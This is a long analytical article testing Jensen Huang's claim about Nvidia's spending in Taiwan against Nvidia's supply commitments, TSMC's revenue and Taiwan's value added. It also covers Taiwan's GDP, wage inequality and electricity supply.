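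The match is not proof, because Huang's numbers are round, his baseline is a range, and the result depends heavily on the choice of quarter. The October quarter was still months away when he said "going to 150", but he would have known Nvidia's purchasing plans. At the end of April, Nvidia had $95 billion of supply commitments due in the remaining 40 weeks of the fiscal year, an annual rate of about $124 billion before any new orders.

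Huang may still be able to settle the question himself. Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) reports that the board reinstated him on 22 November, ten days after he resigned, and that Kress remains chief financial officer. A new American accounting rule will also require Nvidia to disclose its inventory purchases within each line of its expenses, starting with its annual report for fiscal 2028, which it should publish in early 2028. That will replace the estimate of worldwide purchases with an official number, though the rule doesn't require a breakdown by country.

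### When $150 billion becomes plausible

Nvidia has to grow for Taiwan alone to receive $150 billion a year. How much it has to grow depends on its gross margin, Taiwan's share of its purchases, and whether it is still building up inventory. Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia expects a gross margin of 72% to 73% in fiscal 2028, so its cost of revenue should be about 27.5% of sales.

If Taiwan receives 75% of purchases, for example, Nvidia needs to buy $200 billion of goods worldwide. With no change in inventory, that requires sales of $200 billion divided by 0.275, or about $727 billion. The table shows the results for other shares.

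| Taiwan's share of purchases | Worldwide purchases needed | Revenue needed if inventory is flat | Revenue needed if inventory rises by $20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $150 billion | $545 billion | $473 billion |
| 75% | $200 billion | $727 billion | $655 billion |
| 60% | $250 billion | $909 billion | $836 billion |
| 50% | $300 billion | $1,091 billion | $1,018 billion |

Nvidia's worldwide purchases in fiscal 2027 should total less than $150 billion, so its spending in Taiwan can't reach that figure. Revenue for the year should be about $424 billion. Purchases should be about $129 billion if inventory stays flat in the last quarter, or $137 billion if inventory rises by another $8 billion.

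Spending of $150 billion a year in Taiwan is plausible in fiscal 2028 (February 2027 to January 2028) if Nvidia meets its forecast and Taiwan's share of its purchases is two-thirds or more. Nvidia forecasts revenue growth of 75%, which would take sales to about $741 billion and cost of revenue to about $204 billion, close to its $203 billion of supply commitments for that year. Taiwan would have to account for 74% of purchases to receive $150 billion if inventory stays flat, or 67% if inventory rises by $20 billion. If the share is only half, Nvidia would need sales of more than $1 trillion.

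Nvidia's monthly or quarterly spending in Taiwan, annualized, could reach $150 billion before its spending over a full year does. If inventory grows by $8 billion again in the quarter to January 2027, Nvidia's worldwide purchases will run at about $168 billion a year. Taiwan would have to account for 89% of that to reach $150 billion, so even by this measure Nvidia is unlikely to reach the figure before the spring of 2027 unless one counts very generously.

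### TSMC's revenue from Nvidia

The figure can also be checked against the accounts of Nvidia's suppliers, starting with TSMC, which makes its most valuable chips. TSMC's revenue from all its customers was about $122 billion in 2025. It doesn't name its customers in its accounts, but it discloses the share of the largest, which was about a fifth, or about $24 billion. That customer was probably Nvidia, though Apple was the largest for years and is still close in size.

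In January 2026, TSMC forecast that its revenue would grow by close to 30% in dollar terms that year, to about $160 billion. TSMC's revenue from all its customers would thus be only slightly more than the $150 billion that Huang said Nvidia would spend in Taiwan.

Nvidia's share of TSMC's sales has probably risen, because Nvidia is growing faster than TSMC. If its payments to TSMC grew as fast as its own cost of revenue, which is rising by about 78% this fiscal year, they would reach about $43 billion. That would be 27% of TSMC's forecast revenue. Even on more extreme assumptions, with TSMC's sales at $180 billion and Nvidia's share at 30%, the payments would be $54 billion. (TSMC reports by calendar year, so the periods don't quite line up, but a few weeks can't close a gap of this size.)

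If the $43 billion estimate is right, other suppliers in Taiwan would have to receive $57 billion a year to bring the total to $100 billion. Specialist packaging and testing firms can't account for much of that, since even ASE, the largest, expects only $4 billion from advanced packaging and testing this year. Substrate makers are also small compared with TSMC.

The rest would have had to go mainly to the contract manufacturers that assemble Nvidia's boards. Assembly is cheap compared with chips, so these companies could receive tens of billions of dollars from Nvidia only if their bills include expensive parts they bought from others. The check on TSMC therefore supports the same conclusion as Nvidia's own accounts, that Taiwan could have received $100 billion a year only on a broad definition that counts the full amount of Taiwanese companies' invoices.

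### Why server makers' sales can't simply be added

Most of the money that Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron earn from AI servers comes from cloud companies, and a large part of it goes to Nvidia for boards. Their combined sales would easily pass $150 billion, but that total does not measure Nvidia's spending in Taiwan.

Suppose Nvidia pays Taiwanese suppliers $25 to make a board and sells the board to Quanta for $100. Quanta puts it in a rack with $15 of other parts and work, and sells the rack to a cloud company for $115. Adding the suppliers' $25 to Quanta's $115 gives $140 of "Nvidia business in Taiwan", but Nvidia spent only $25 there. The sum counts that $25 twice, because Quanta's $115 already includes it. The $115 also includes Nvidia's gross profit of $75.

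The same problem exists further up the supply chain. If Kinsus sells a substrate to a packaging company, which then bills Nvidia for it, adding the two companies' sales counts the substrate twice. Only the packaging company's bill is Nvidia's spending. To measure what Taiwan earns, one would instead add up each company's sales minus what it bought from others.

Nvidia's sales to direct customers suggest how much money may flow in the other direction. Direct customers are those that buy from Nvidia itself, and they can be server makers or cloud companies. Libnanews reported that three unnamed direct customers accounted for 14%, 11% and 11% of revenue in the October quarter. Together they bought about $42 billion of Nvidia's products.

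If all three were Taiwanese server makers, which is possible but unconfirmed, they would have bought more from Nvidia in those three months than the estimated $37 billion Nvidia bought from all its suppliers worldwide. Some of these sales may go through the server makers' subsidiaries in Mexico, the United States or elsewhere and not appear in Taiwan's trade statistics. But adding Taiwanese server sales to Nvidia's spending probably counts much of Nvidia's income as its expenses.

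## What counts as spent in Taiwan, and what Taiwan keeps

Huang's $100 billion is consistent with Nvidia's accounts only under a broad reading of "in Taiwan". The phrase can mean that Nvidia paid a Taiwanese company, wherever the work was done, or that the goods were made in Taiwan, whoever owned the factory. The narrowest meaning is value added in Taiwan, which is roughly what remains for wages, profits and taxes there after producers pay their foreign suppliers.

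### Four purchases

Suppose TSMC makes a wafer for Nvidia in Arizona and flies it to Taiwan for packaging. Nvidia pays TSMC for both steps, so the whole bill goes to a Taiwanese company, but only the packaging happens in Taiwan. The wages and profit from making the wafer belong to American GDP. (Taiwan's customs office would normally record the wafer as an import and the finished package, at its full value, as an export, so export figures exaggerate Taiwan's part too.)

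Memory is harder to classify because it depends on who buys it. If Nvidia buys directly from SK Hynix, its money goes to South Korea, but if a Taiwanese company buys the memory and passes on the cost, Nvidia pays that company. Either way, Taiwan adds value only by joining the memory to the processor. Nvidia seems to buy a lot of memory directly, but it might still count that money as spent in Taiwan because the memory is sent there.

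In October 2026 South Korea supplied 18.9% of Taiwan's imports, or about $13 billion, and overtook China and Hong Kong as the biggest source for the first time. Taiwan's finance ministry attributed this to soaring memory demand and prices, according to UDN's *10月出口創紀錄寫5大亮點 連36紅為史上最長成長週期*. Some of the $13 billion was for goods other than memory and customers other than Nvidia. But WAM's *Korea's exports hit US$115.3 billion in October* (2026) reported that South Korea's chip exports to all countries were 259% higher than a year earlier. Price rises on that scale could add billions of dollars to Nvidia's "spending in Taiwan".

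Micron is the reverse case, an American company that makes memory in Taiwan. Nvidia's payments for that memory go to a foreign company, but the production and wages are Taiwanese. CommonWealth Magazine's *Micron's Pay Packages Show Just How Wide Taiwan's AI Wage Gap* (2026) uses Micron's record pay as its main example of how far chip workers' wages have pulled ahead of other workers'.

If Foxconn builds a rack in Texas or Mexico, the buyer (usually a cloud company, not Nvidia) pays a Taiwanese company for work done in North America. Taiwan's contribution is mostly the chips, boards and other parts it ships to the plant. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Taiwan's exports to Mexico almost quadrupled to more than $3.69 billion in September 2025, making Mexico Taiwan's third-largest export market that month.

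The gap between Taiwan's export orders and its exports gives a rough idea of how much Taiwanese companies make elsewhere. From January to October 2026, Taiwanese companies took $943 billion of foreign orders, according to DIGITIMES, while only $758 billion of goods left Taiwan. Part of the $185 billion difference is work for factories abroad. The rest is goods that companies haven't delivered yet, which add up to a lot when orders are growing by nearly 60% a year.

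A chip that TSMC makes and packages entirely in Taiwan counts as Taiwanese in the first two senses but only mostly in the third, because TSMC buys some of its chemicals, gases and blank wafers from abroad, and that money is not Taiwanese value added. GDP is a gross measure, so statisticians don't deduct the wear on TSMC's imported machines from value added. But TSMC eventually has to replace those machines, mostly with more imports, so Taiwan keeps less than the full value added. In October, Taiwan imported $16.3 billion of capital equipment, more than twice as much as a year earlier, according to UDN's *傳產10月出口平均增幅為25.7％ 復甦基礎…更穩了*.

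| Purchase | Paid to a Taiwanese company? | Produced on the island? | Value added on the island |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC wafer from Arizona, packaged in Taiwan | Yes | Packaging only | Packaging only |
| Korean memory, packaged in Taiwan | Only if a Taiwanese company resells it | No, apart from the packaging | Packaging only |
| Foxconn rack from Texas or Mexico | Yes, though often not by Nvidia | No, apart from parts shipped from Taiwan | Taiwanese parts and some head-office work |
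| Chip made wholly in Taiwan | Yes | Yes | Most of the price, minus imported materials |

### From payments to value added

A producer's value added is the value of its output minus the inputs it bought from others. A baker who buys $30 of flour and power and sells $100 of bread adds $70. The $70 covers the baker's wages, profit, taxes and the wear on the oven. A country's GDP is the sum of value added across all its producers, apart from an adjustment for taxes on products.

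HotHardware (2026) wrote that $150 billion is more than the annual GDP of over half the world's countries. That may be true, but it compares gross payments with net output. GDP counts only the value added within a country, while much of the $150 billion would go to companies in South Korea, Japan, the United States and elsewhere.

Comparing Taiwan's exports with its GDP can be misleading, because the exports contain many parts that Taiwan first imported. The government expects excess saving (national saving minus investment at home) of NT$9.37 trillion this year, or 26.95% of GDP, according to 世界新聞網's *台經濟成長上修13.28% 創48年新高 明年人均GDP挑戰5萬美元* (2026). This implies a GDP of about NT$34.8 trillion, or roughly $1.1 trillion. *近48年來新高！台灣全年經濟成長上看13.28％ 明年可達6.51%* (鍾, 2026) reports that the government also expects $938.6 billion of goods exports. That is more than 80% of GDP, but Taiwan doesn't send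 80% of what it produces abroad.

Any estimate of the Taiwanese value added from Nvidia's spending depends on a guess about what the money buys. The example below assumes that Huang's $100 billion figure is correct and uses the broad definition that makes it plausible. TSMC's share is set at $43 billion, in line with the estimate from its accounts, and $3 billion of that is assumed to be for wafers from Arizona. Nobody has published the split of the remaining $57 billion, so those rows are only illustrative.

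The percentages are also assumptions. TSMC's is high because about half of its revenue is operating profit, and wages and depreciation also count as value added. The percentages include what TSMC and the other companies pay local suppliers, except the part those suppliers spend on imports.

| What Nvidia's money buys | Paid ($ billion) | Produced in Taiwan ($ billion) | Taiwanese value added, share | Taiwanese value added ($ billion) |
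|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC chips and packaging from Taiwan | 40 | 40 | 75% | 30 |
| TSMC wafers from Arizona | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Substrates, testing and other packaging | 7 | 7 | 50% | 3.5 |
| Board assembly and Taiwanese parts | 20 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Foreign memory and other imported parts | 30 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 67 | | 43.5 |

Of the $100 billion, $67 billion therefore pays for production on the island, and about $44 billion is value added in Taiwan. That value added is about 4% of Taiwan's GDP. Dividing the full $100 billion by GDP would give a misleading 9%. With the same mix, spending of $150 billion would produce about $65 billion of value added.

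The result depends most on how much of the money goes on to foreign suppliers. If imported parts cost $45 billion and Taiwanese board work only $5 billion, value added falls to $36 billion. If TSMC's share is 85% instead of 75%, value added rises to $47.5 billion. Between a third and a half of the headline figure seems reasonable, but not much more.

Taiwan would not lose the whole 4% of GDP if Nvidia's orders disappeared, because TSMC could sell some of the capacity to other customers. People in Taiwan also don't get all of that 4%. Statisticians count TSMC's profit in Taiwan's GDP wherever its shareholders live, and foreign investors own roughly 70% of the company. TSMC reinvests most of its profit, but much of the dividend money goes abroad.

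### Taiwan's economy in 2026

In late November 2026, Taiwan's government raised its growth forecast for the year from 11.05% to 13.28%, which would be the highest rate in almost half a century. The economy grew 8.76% in 2025, according to The Standard's *Taiwan's economy expected to grow at its fastest rate* (2026), which reported both figures. The Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, an independent forecaster, predicted a slightly lower 12.16% in October, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan economic growth in 2026 to be highest in 39 years* (2026). The government expects growth to slow to 6.51% in 2027.

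In October, Taiwan exported $47.6 billion of information, communication and audio-video products, a category that includes servers and graphics cards, and $31.2 billion of chips. The two main technology categories made up 83% of all exports, according to *AI需求帶動科技產品出口 台灣10月貿易總額創歷史新高* (何, 2026). Taiwan probably keeps less of each dollar in the server category than in the chip category, since a server contains a lot of imported memory and other parts.

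Imports of components have risen along with exports. According to RTTNews' *Taiwan Trade Surplus Grows In October* (2026), Taiwan imported 126.4% more information, communication and audio-video products in October than a year earlier. Total imports rose 75.1%, while exports rose 58.9%. The finance ministry attributed the increase in imports to higher commodity prices, the division of AI industry work between countries, and exporters' need for materials, according to UDN's *首度突破900億美元大關 10月出口再衝單月新高、連36紅*.

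From January to October, Taiwan's trade surplus with the United States was $191 billion, according to UDN. Its surplus with the world was slightly smaller, at $188.5 billion, based on the totals in NOWnews今日新聞's *創歷史新高！台灣10月出口首破900億美元 AI需求帶旺電子業* (2026). Taiwan therefore ran a small deficit with all other countries combined, because it buys memory, machines and fuel from them and sells finished electronics to Americans. If an American company buys a $100 server from Taiwan, the bilateral surplus grows by $100, even if $40 of that is for Korean memory. This makes the surplus with the United States a poor measure of what Taiwan earns from American customers such as Nvidia.

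Higher prices account for much of the export boom. The government expects the dollar value of goods exports to rise by 46.7% this year, but real exports of goods and services to rise by only 24%. The two measures differ in coverage, so inflation doesn't explain the whole gap. The statistics office said shortages had made memory and chip substrates more expensive, according to ABC Color's *Taiwán prevé un crecimiento del PIB del 13,28 % en 2026* (2026). Taiwanese companies such as Unimicron and Kinsus benefit from higher substrate prices, while higher memory prices mostly benefit South Korea.

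Taiwan's growth comes from investment as well as exports. In the third quarter, GDP was 14.39% higher than a year earlier. Investment contributed 6.41 percentage points and net foreign demand 4.84 points (黃, 2026, *創48年新高！主計總處估今年經濟成長率「破13%」、明年人均GDP破5萬美元*). The investment figure includes imported machines, which statisticians then subtract from net foreign demand, so the two figures overstate how much investment contributed to production in Taiwan and understate how much trade did. Much of the investment is also for factories that will fill foreign orders.

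Taiwan doesn't spend or invest most of the extra money at home. Excess saving was NT$5.76 trillion in 2025, and the government expects it to pass NT$11 trillion in 2027, or 30% of GDP. This money generally goes into foreign assets, such as American bonds. Taiwanese companies, banks and households own those assets, so the money still belongs to Taiwan.

### Who gets the gains

Most workers' pay has risen little during the boom. GDP grew by 14.36% over the first three quarters of 2026, while average regular pay, which excludes bonuses and overtime, grew by 0.98% after inflation. Regular pay averaged NT$49,152 a month (about $1,500), and the median was NT$39,429, according to UDN's *前九月平均月薪4.91萬元 仍有近七成勞工領不到*. With bonuses and overtime included, real pay rose by 2.6%, the most for those months in 11 years but still far less than GDP.

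Over a longer period, pay has grown least in the middle of the pay scale. Between 2020 and 2026, regular pay for full-time Taiwanese employees rose 20.1% at the bottom tenth of the scale and 19.3% at the eighth tenth, but only 12.4% at the seventh, according to NOWnews今日新聞's *有統計以來最高！今年前3季經常性薪資平均數、中位數增幅破3%* (2026). Prices rose about 13.9% over the same period, according to UDN's *六年平均月薪漲近7千元 扣除通膨實質僅增1千元* (2026), so regular pay at the seventh tenth buys slightly less than it did in 2020. Officials say that minimum wage increases helped people at the bottom and that the strong economy raised pay near the top.

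The growing industries employ a small share of Taiwan's workers. Of about 11 million workers, about 300,000 make chips and about a million work in electronics and IT manufacturing as a whole, according to UDN. Around seven million work in services. Some of the extra production comes from longer hours instead of new jobs. In September, workers at electronic component makers averaged 28.3 hours of overtime, the most for any September in 47 years.

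Even among companies, the gains are concentrated in electronics. *Lawmakers debate wealth-sharing policies as AI-related gains push Taiwan toward K-shaped economy* (Chuang, 2026) reported that pre-tax profits rose by 33.7% at listed electronics companies in 2025, against 12.86% for all listed companies. The combined profits of the other listed companies probably fell, because they could have risen only if electronics companies had made less than 38% of all profits the year before. TSMC approved NT$206 billion (over $6 billion) of bonuses and profit sharing for 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Outside TSMC, ordinary Taiwanese remain detached from its bonuses, Taiwan's 10% growth* (2026). It employs less than 1% of Taiwan's workers. A supermarket worker in Taipei told the newspaper that he earned NT$200 an hour, NT$4 above the legal minimum, and had never felt the benefits of the chip boom.

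The best evidence is how GDP is divided between workers and companies. Employees' pay fell to 41.27% of GDP in 2025, the lowest on record, while companies' operating surplus rose to a record 38.19%, according to UDN's *GDP分配兩樣情 受僱人員報酬占比探底、營業盈餘創高*. Employees' pay was about half of GDP in the early 1990s.

Tsai Yu-tai, an official at the statistics office, replied that this mostly reflects which industries are growing. Chip factories need expensive machines and fairly few people, so pay is 32.7% of value added in manufacturing, compared with 47.3% in services. Tsai also said that the pay share excludes the dividends households receive from company profits.

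Tsai's explanation of the falling share is convincing, but the point about dividends is weaker. Dividends go to shareholders, and many of TSMC's are foreign. *GDP高成長 為何七成勞工無感？* (2026), an editorial in the newspaper 經濟日報, says the richest fifth of Taiwanese households have about six times the disposable income of the poorest fifth, and that the gap grows to 67 times when assets are included. Dividends from the chip boom probably make inequality worse.

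The government has a better answer to another popular statistic, that about 70% of employees earn less than the average. Most employees earn less than the average in most countries, because a few very high salaries pull it up. The statistics office says growing numbers of migrant and part-time workers have pushed Taiwan's share up. Among full-time Taiwanese employees, the share fell from 70.87% in 2024 to 70.24% in 2026, according to UDN's *前三季實質總薪資成長2.6%創11年同期最高 近七成低於平均經常性薪資*. The drop is tiny, but it counts against the claim that the pay gap is widening quickly.

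Older industries are also recovering. Exports outside the two main technology categories were 25.7% higher in October than a year earlier, and Tsai Mei-na, the finance ministry's head of statistics, said the recovery was becoming more solid. Some of the growth still comes from the AI boom, since machinery exports rose largely because of demand for chipmaking equipment, and some reflects the price of oil.

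Yang Chin-long, the central bank governor, has warned of a "K-shaped" economy, in which one group prospers while another stagnates. The editorial calls for profit sharing, wider employee share ownership and help for service companies to become more productive. The government has mainly raised the minimum wage, which is NT$29,500 a month this year. Its 2027 forecast also includes a cash handout of NT$10,000 (about $300) per person, which it expects to add 0.35 percentage points to growth.

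### Electricity

At the staff event, Huang singled out one local input, energy. "Mayor, we could use more energy in Taiwan," he told Chiang Wan-an, adding that people need rice but "AI labor needs electricity". According to the Taipei Times, he also called growth in energy fundamental to Taiwan's GDP. He was talking mainly about running AI and robots, which needs data centers, but Taiwan's chip factories already use far more power than its AI data centers do.

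TSMC used about 8% of Taiwan's electricity in 2023, and S&P Global Ratings estimated in 2024 that its share could reach 24% by 2030. Advanced chips take more steps to make, and the machines that print their finest patterns use a lot of power. The factories run day and night, so solar power alone can't supply them.

Wu and LaMattina reported growing concern over whether the grid can keep up with the AI industry. Spare capacity is usually measured by the reserve margin, which is spare generating capacity as a percentage of peak demand, and Taiwan plans for 15%. Supply is often tightest in the evening, when solar output has gone but factories and households still need power. Taiwan can't import electricity to cover a shortfall because it has no cables to other countries' grids.

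Northern Taiwan uses more power than it generates, and in 2024 the state utility, Taipower, stopped approving large new data centers there. Chiang can do little to provide more energy beyond helping with matters such as permits and sites for substations, because the national government and Taipower decide what power stations to build.

The government has mainly turned to natural gas for more power. Gas already generates more than 40% of Taiwan's electricity, and Taipower is adding gas-fired units while the state builds more import terminals. The government also wants more solar and offshore wind, though wind projects have run late. Officials have repeatedly said that supply will be sufficient until at least 2030. Even if total supply is sufficient, they could still have trouble delivering power to the places where companies want to build.

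Nuclear power is the most disputed option. Taiwan shut its last working reactor, at the Maanshan plant, in May 2025. In a referendum that August, about 4.3 million people voted to restart the plant and 1.5 million voted against, but the yes vote fell short of the required quarter of the electorate, about 5 million. In November 2025, the economy ministry nevertheless accepted Taipower's assessment that a restart was feasible. Taipower expected the safety inspections to take one and a half to two years, so on that schedule Maanshan could not supply power before mid-2027.

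Electricity also affects how much of Nvidia's money Taiwan keeps. TSMC pays a Taiwanese utility for power, but the utility buys nearly all its fuel abroad. When gas and coal prices rise, a larger share of the bill leaves the island.

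## Forecast, plan and binding commitment

Huang's remark did not oblige Nvidia to buy anything. Nvidia has separately made binding commitments to pay suppliers for future purchases and capacity. These supply commitments reached $390 billion in October 2026, but the total covers every country, most of the recent increase is for memory, and Nvidia can still change part of it.

### Who loses if demand falls

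A company can tell a supplier about future purchases in several ways, and they differ mainly in who bears the loss if customers stop wanting the product.

| Type | What Nvidia has promised | Who loses if demand falls |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Nothing; it says what it expects to need | The supplier, if it has built for the forecast |
| Intention | Nothing enforceable; it says what it means to buy | The supplier, in the same way |
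| Cancellable order | To buy certain goods unless it cancels in time | Mostly the supplier, though Nvidia may owe a fee |
| Non-cancellable order | To pay whether or not it still needs the goods | Nvidia |
| Prepayment | It has already paid | Nvidia, which holds a credit for goods it doesn't need |

Suppliers often have to act on forecasts before they have firm orders, because a new factory takes years to build. A company that waits may have nothing to sell when the orders come. Nvidia's stated intention to buy is slightly safer to rely on than a forecast, because Nvidia controls its own orders, but a supplier can't enforce either one.

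Memory makers have recently pushed for firmer contracts. Reuters, in *Micron joins rivals pitching AI deals as cure for memory's boom-bust cycle*, described five-year "take-or-pay" deals, under which a customer must buy Micron's chips or pay anyway. In June 2026 Micron said customers such as Nvidia had committed $22 billion to secure supplies. Some have also paid deposits, which protect Micron better than a promise because it already holds the money.

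The parties can renegotiate even a non-cancellable contract. Ben Barringer, an analyst at the investment firm Quilter Cheviot, told Reuters that in the pessimistic view, "these contracts only hold while supply remains tight". A memory maker that hopes to sell to Nvidia for another decade may prefer to renegotiate rather than force the company to take chips it can't use. The two sides might then share the loss.

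### Where Huang's sentence fits

Only the second half of Huang's sentence, "going to 150", is about the future. It is partly an intention, because Nvidia decides how much it orders, and partly a forecast, because Nvidia can't decide how much its customers will buy. Huang gave no date, supplier or contract, so the remark was much less firm than a pledge, which is what some outlets called it.

An unscripted answer at a staff event is a weaker commitment than a formal statement, and Nvidia is cautious even about its formal statements. In its quarterly filing for the period to July, Nvidia (2026) lists "plan", "expect" and "will" among the words that mark a forward-looking statement. It warns investors not to rely unduly on such statements and accepts no duty to update them unless the law requires it.

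Nvidia's contracts at the time were also too small to be what Huang was describing. The latest total before he spoke, from the end of April 2026, was $119 billion. That covered everything Nvidia had committed to buy from suppliers in all countries and all future years, and it was less than the $150 billion for a single year in Taiwan.

### From $119 billion to $390 billion

Supply commitments more than tripled in the six months after April. They rose to $279 billion in July, according to Nvidia, and to $390 billion in October, according to Tom's Hardware. A year earlier, in October 2025, Nvidia had reported just $50.3 billion, and in January 2026 the total was $95.2 billion. (Nvidia called those two figures "total supply-related commitments", so they may not be perfectly comparable with the later ones.)

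Nvidia's July filing splits the total by the fiscal year in which it falls due, and Tom's Hardware reported the same split for October.

| Due in | At 26 July 2026 | At 25 October 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 | $92 billion | $69 billion | −$23 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 | $87 billion | $203 billion | +$116 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $88 billion | $92 billion | +$4 billion |
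| Fiscal 2030 and later | $12 billion | $26 billion | +$14 billion |
| Total | $279 billion | $390 billion | +$111 billion |

The figures in the October column add up to the stated total. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026), citing the commentary by Nvidia's chief financial officer, gives the same total and the same $203 billion for fiscal 2028. Nearly all of the autumn's increase is for that year. Nvidia has now committed to about as much for fiscal 2028 as its sales forecast implies it will need, so substantial contractual commitments support the forecast.

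The $69 billion for the rest of fiscal 2027 is surprisingly large. It falls due within 14 weeks, while Nvidia's purchases in the October quarter were only about $37 billion. If suppliers deliver goods worth the full $69 billion, Nvidia's inventory will grow by more than $30 billion in a single quarter. Its worldwide purchases for the year would then be about $161 billion, compared with $129 billion to $137 billion at its recent pace. Even then, Taiwan would have to receive 93% of the $161 billion for spending there to reach $150 billion.

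More likely, some of the $69 billion is prepayment for memory or factory capacity, or some deliveries will slip into the next fiscal year. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia's commitments have typically included prepayments.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* reaches a much bigger total by adding cloud contracts, data center leases, planned share purchases and guarantees for customers' debts to the $279 billion of supply commitments in July. According to the filing, supply commitments rose by $160 billion in one quarter, not the nearly $250 billion in the article's headline. Capital expenditure is a very small part of what Nvidia has promised, at $8 billion worldwide in July.

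### How firm the commitments are

In the notes to the accounts in its filing, Nvidia says that some supply agreements "may be cancelable, rescheduled, or adjustable" before it places firm orders. This seems to conflict with the section on risks, where Nvidia says that it "may be unable to reduce these commitments" if demand disappoints.

Both can be true because the $390 billion total mixes several kinds of agreement. Under some, a supplier buys materials to Nvidia's criteria before Nvidia places a firm order. Until it places that order, Nvidia can change its plans, though it may have to pay for doing so. Under a take-or-pay memory contract, Nvidia must pay for the agreed memory even if it doesn't take it. Nvidia doesn't break down the total by type of agreement, so outsiders can't tell how much it would owe if it stopped ordering.

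In July, Nvidia evidently expected to need nearly all the supply it had committed to buy. It had set aside $2.1 billion for orders it no longer thought it could use, less than 1% of those commitments.

### The H20 write-down of 2025

In April 2025, the American government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20, a processor designed for Chinese customers. Demand for the H20 collapsed, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge in the quarter that ended that month.

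The charge covered both finished or half-finished goods and orders that Nvidia could no longer cancel. Nvidia's provisions across all products came to about $5.3 billion that quarter, based on the half-year and second-quarter figures in its 2026 filing. About $3 billion of this was for goods it had promised to buy but had not yet received. Its gross margin fell to about 60%, then recovered to 72.4% the next quarter.

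So the loss from the unfinished orders fell largely on Nvidia, as expected with non-cancellable contracts. Nvidia did get some money back. In the next quarter it reversed $501 million of provisions for the H20 and other products after selling goods it had written down and settling with suppliers.

A general fall in AI spending would be worse in at least one way. In 2025 demand for Nvidia's other products was still rising fast, so suppliers could switch to making those. If all demand fell together, Nvidia and its suppliers would have little other use for the capacity. If Nvidia didn't need a tenth of its $390 billion but had to pay for it anyway, it would lose up to $39 billion, about half of its operating income in the October quarter, which it put at $77.5 billion. Nvidia could afford the loss, but it would be unlikely to keep increasing its orders in Taiwan.

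Nvidia had a second, smaller problem with China in the first half of fiscal 2027, when it took a $0.4 billion charge for the H200, a more powerful chip. This time the American government had granted licences, but the Chinese government restricted the sales.

### Why the total is not a Taiwan figure

Nvidia has $203 billion of commitments for fiscal 2028, but it breaks its commitments down only by year and gives no figure for Taiwan or any other country. The total therefore doesn't show how much of Huang's $150 billion is already committed.

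Nvidia's disclosures suggest that Taiwan's share of the commitments has fallen. Colette Kress said that the rise from $119 billion to $279 billion was "primarily for memory procurement", according to Jon Peddie Research's *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27*. Nvidia gave the same explanation for the rise to $390 billion, Tom's Hardware reported. If "primarily" means more than half, memory accounts for at least $135 billion of the $271 billion added since April. Most of that memory will come from South Korean companies.

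If Taiwan receives $150 billion of the $203 billion, Nvidia can spend at most $53 billion elsewhere. Each Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, or 2,304 gigabits. According to Tom's Hardware, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00 to $3.30 per gigabit in 2027. At that price, the memory for one GPU would cost around $7,000.

Fubon Research, the research arm of a Taiwanese brokerage, expects Nvidia to supply 8.2 million data center GPUs in 2026 and 12.4 million in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware. If Nvidia supplies about 10 million in 2027, the high-bandwidth memory alone would cost around $70 billion. That is well over $53 billion, and it excludes other kinds of memory, Japanese substrates, and packaging in Arizona and South Korea.

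The estimate assumes that every GPU has as much memory as a Rubin and that all suppliers charge what SK Hynix does. It could easily be off by $10 billion or $20 billion. Nvidia will probably buy more in fiscal 2028 than it has committed to so far. Even so, whether Nvidia reaches Huang's figure may depend more on whether Korean memory shipped to Taiwan counts as spending there than on how fast Nvidia grows.

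### The case that Nvidia will reach $150 billion

Going from $100 billion to $150 billion a year is an increase of 50%, which is modest next to the 75% revenue growth Nvidia expects in fiscal 2028. Its costs should grow slightly faster than its revenue, because its margin is lower than it was for most of this year. The increase to $150 billion is therefore plausible if Nvidia was really spending $100 billion a year in Taiwan in 2026, though that earlier figure is harder to believe.

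Huang's statements after the staff event support the same conclusion. In June he told reporters that Nvidia had doubled its capacity for late 2026, that the second half of 2027 would be "so much bigger than this year", and that everybody had to be prepared, according to the Taipei Times. Several of the suppliers' new lines in Taiwan are due to start production in 2027.

Nvidia has also raised its forecasts as it has found more supply. In August its customers' forecasts pointed to demand doubling the following year, but Nvidia thought its supply chain could support growth of only about 70%, according to Tom's Hardware. By November it had raised that estimate to 75%. If customers really want twice as much and Nvidia can deliver only 75% more, customers could cut their plans by an eighth before Nvidia sold any less.

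If suppliers keep raising their prices, Nvidia could also reach $150 billion without receiving 50% more goods.

If demand weakened, Nvidia's commitments would also keep its spending up for a while, because it would have to go on paying for non-cancellable orders as unsold stock piled up. This happened on a small scale with the H20. Nvidia's spending in Taiwan could even reach $150 billion a year just as its sales began to fall.

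### The case that it won't

Customers' forecasts don't commit them to buy, and buyers tend to exaggerate their needs when a product is scarce. At the end of July, Nvidia held only $2.8 billion in advance payments from customers, compared with the $279 billion it had committed to suppliers. Customers have also placed purchase orders, but Nvidia doesn't say how many they could cancel. Nvidia may therefore have promised its suppliers much more than its customers have promised Nvidia.

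Huang told senior executives at a meeting in August that he was concerned about the volumes of wafers and memory Nvidia had committed to buy, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Tom's Hardware. Large cloud companies were trying to rely less on Nvidia by using other AI chips. In November an analyst asked Kress whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against such chips, and she largely avoided the question.

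Some of the demand also depends on Nvidia's financial backing. It has agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for an Ohio data center campus that OpenAI will use. In July it had $36 billion of agreements with smaller cloud companies that buy its hardware. Under these agreements, Nvidia may have to pay for computing capacity that the companies fail to sell. These arrangements bring in sales that might not otherwise happen. But if the AI boom ends, Nvidia could have to pay for surplus chips and its customers' surplus data centers at the same time.

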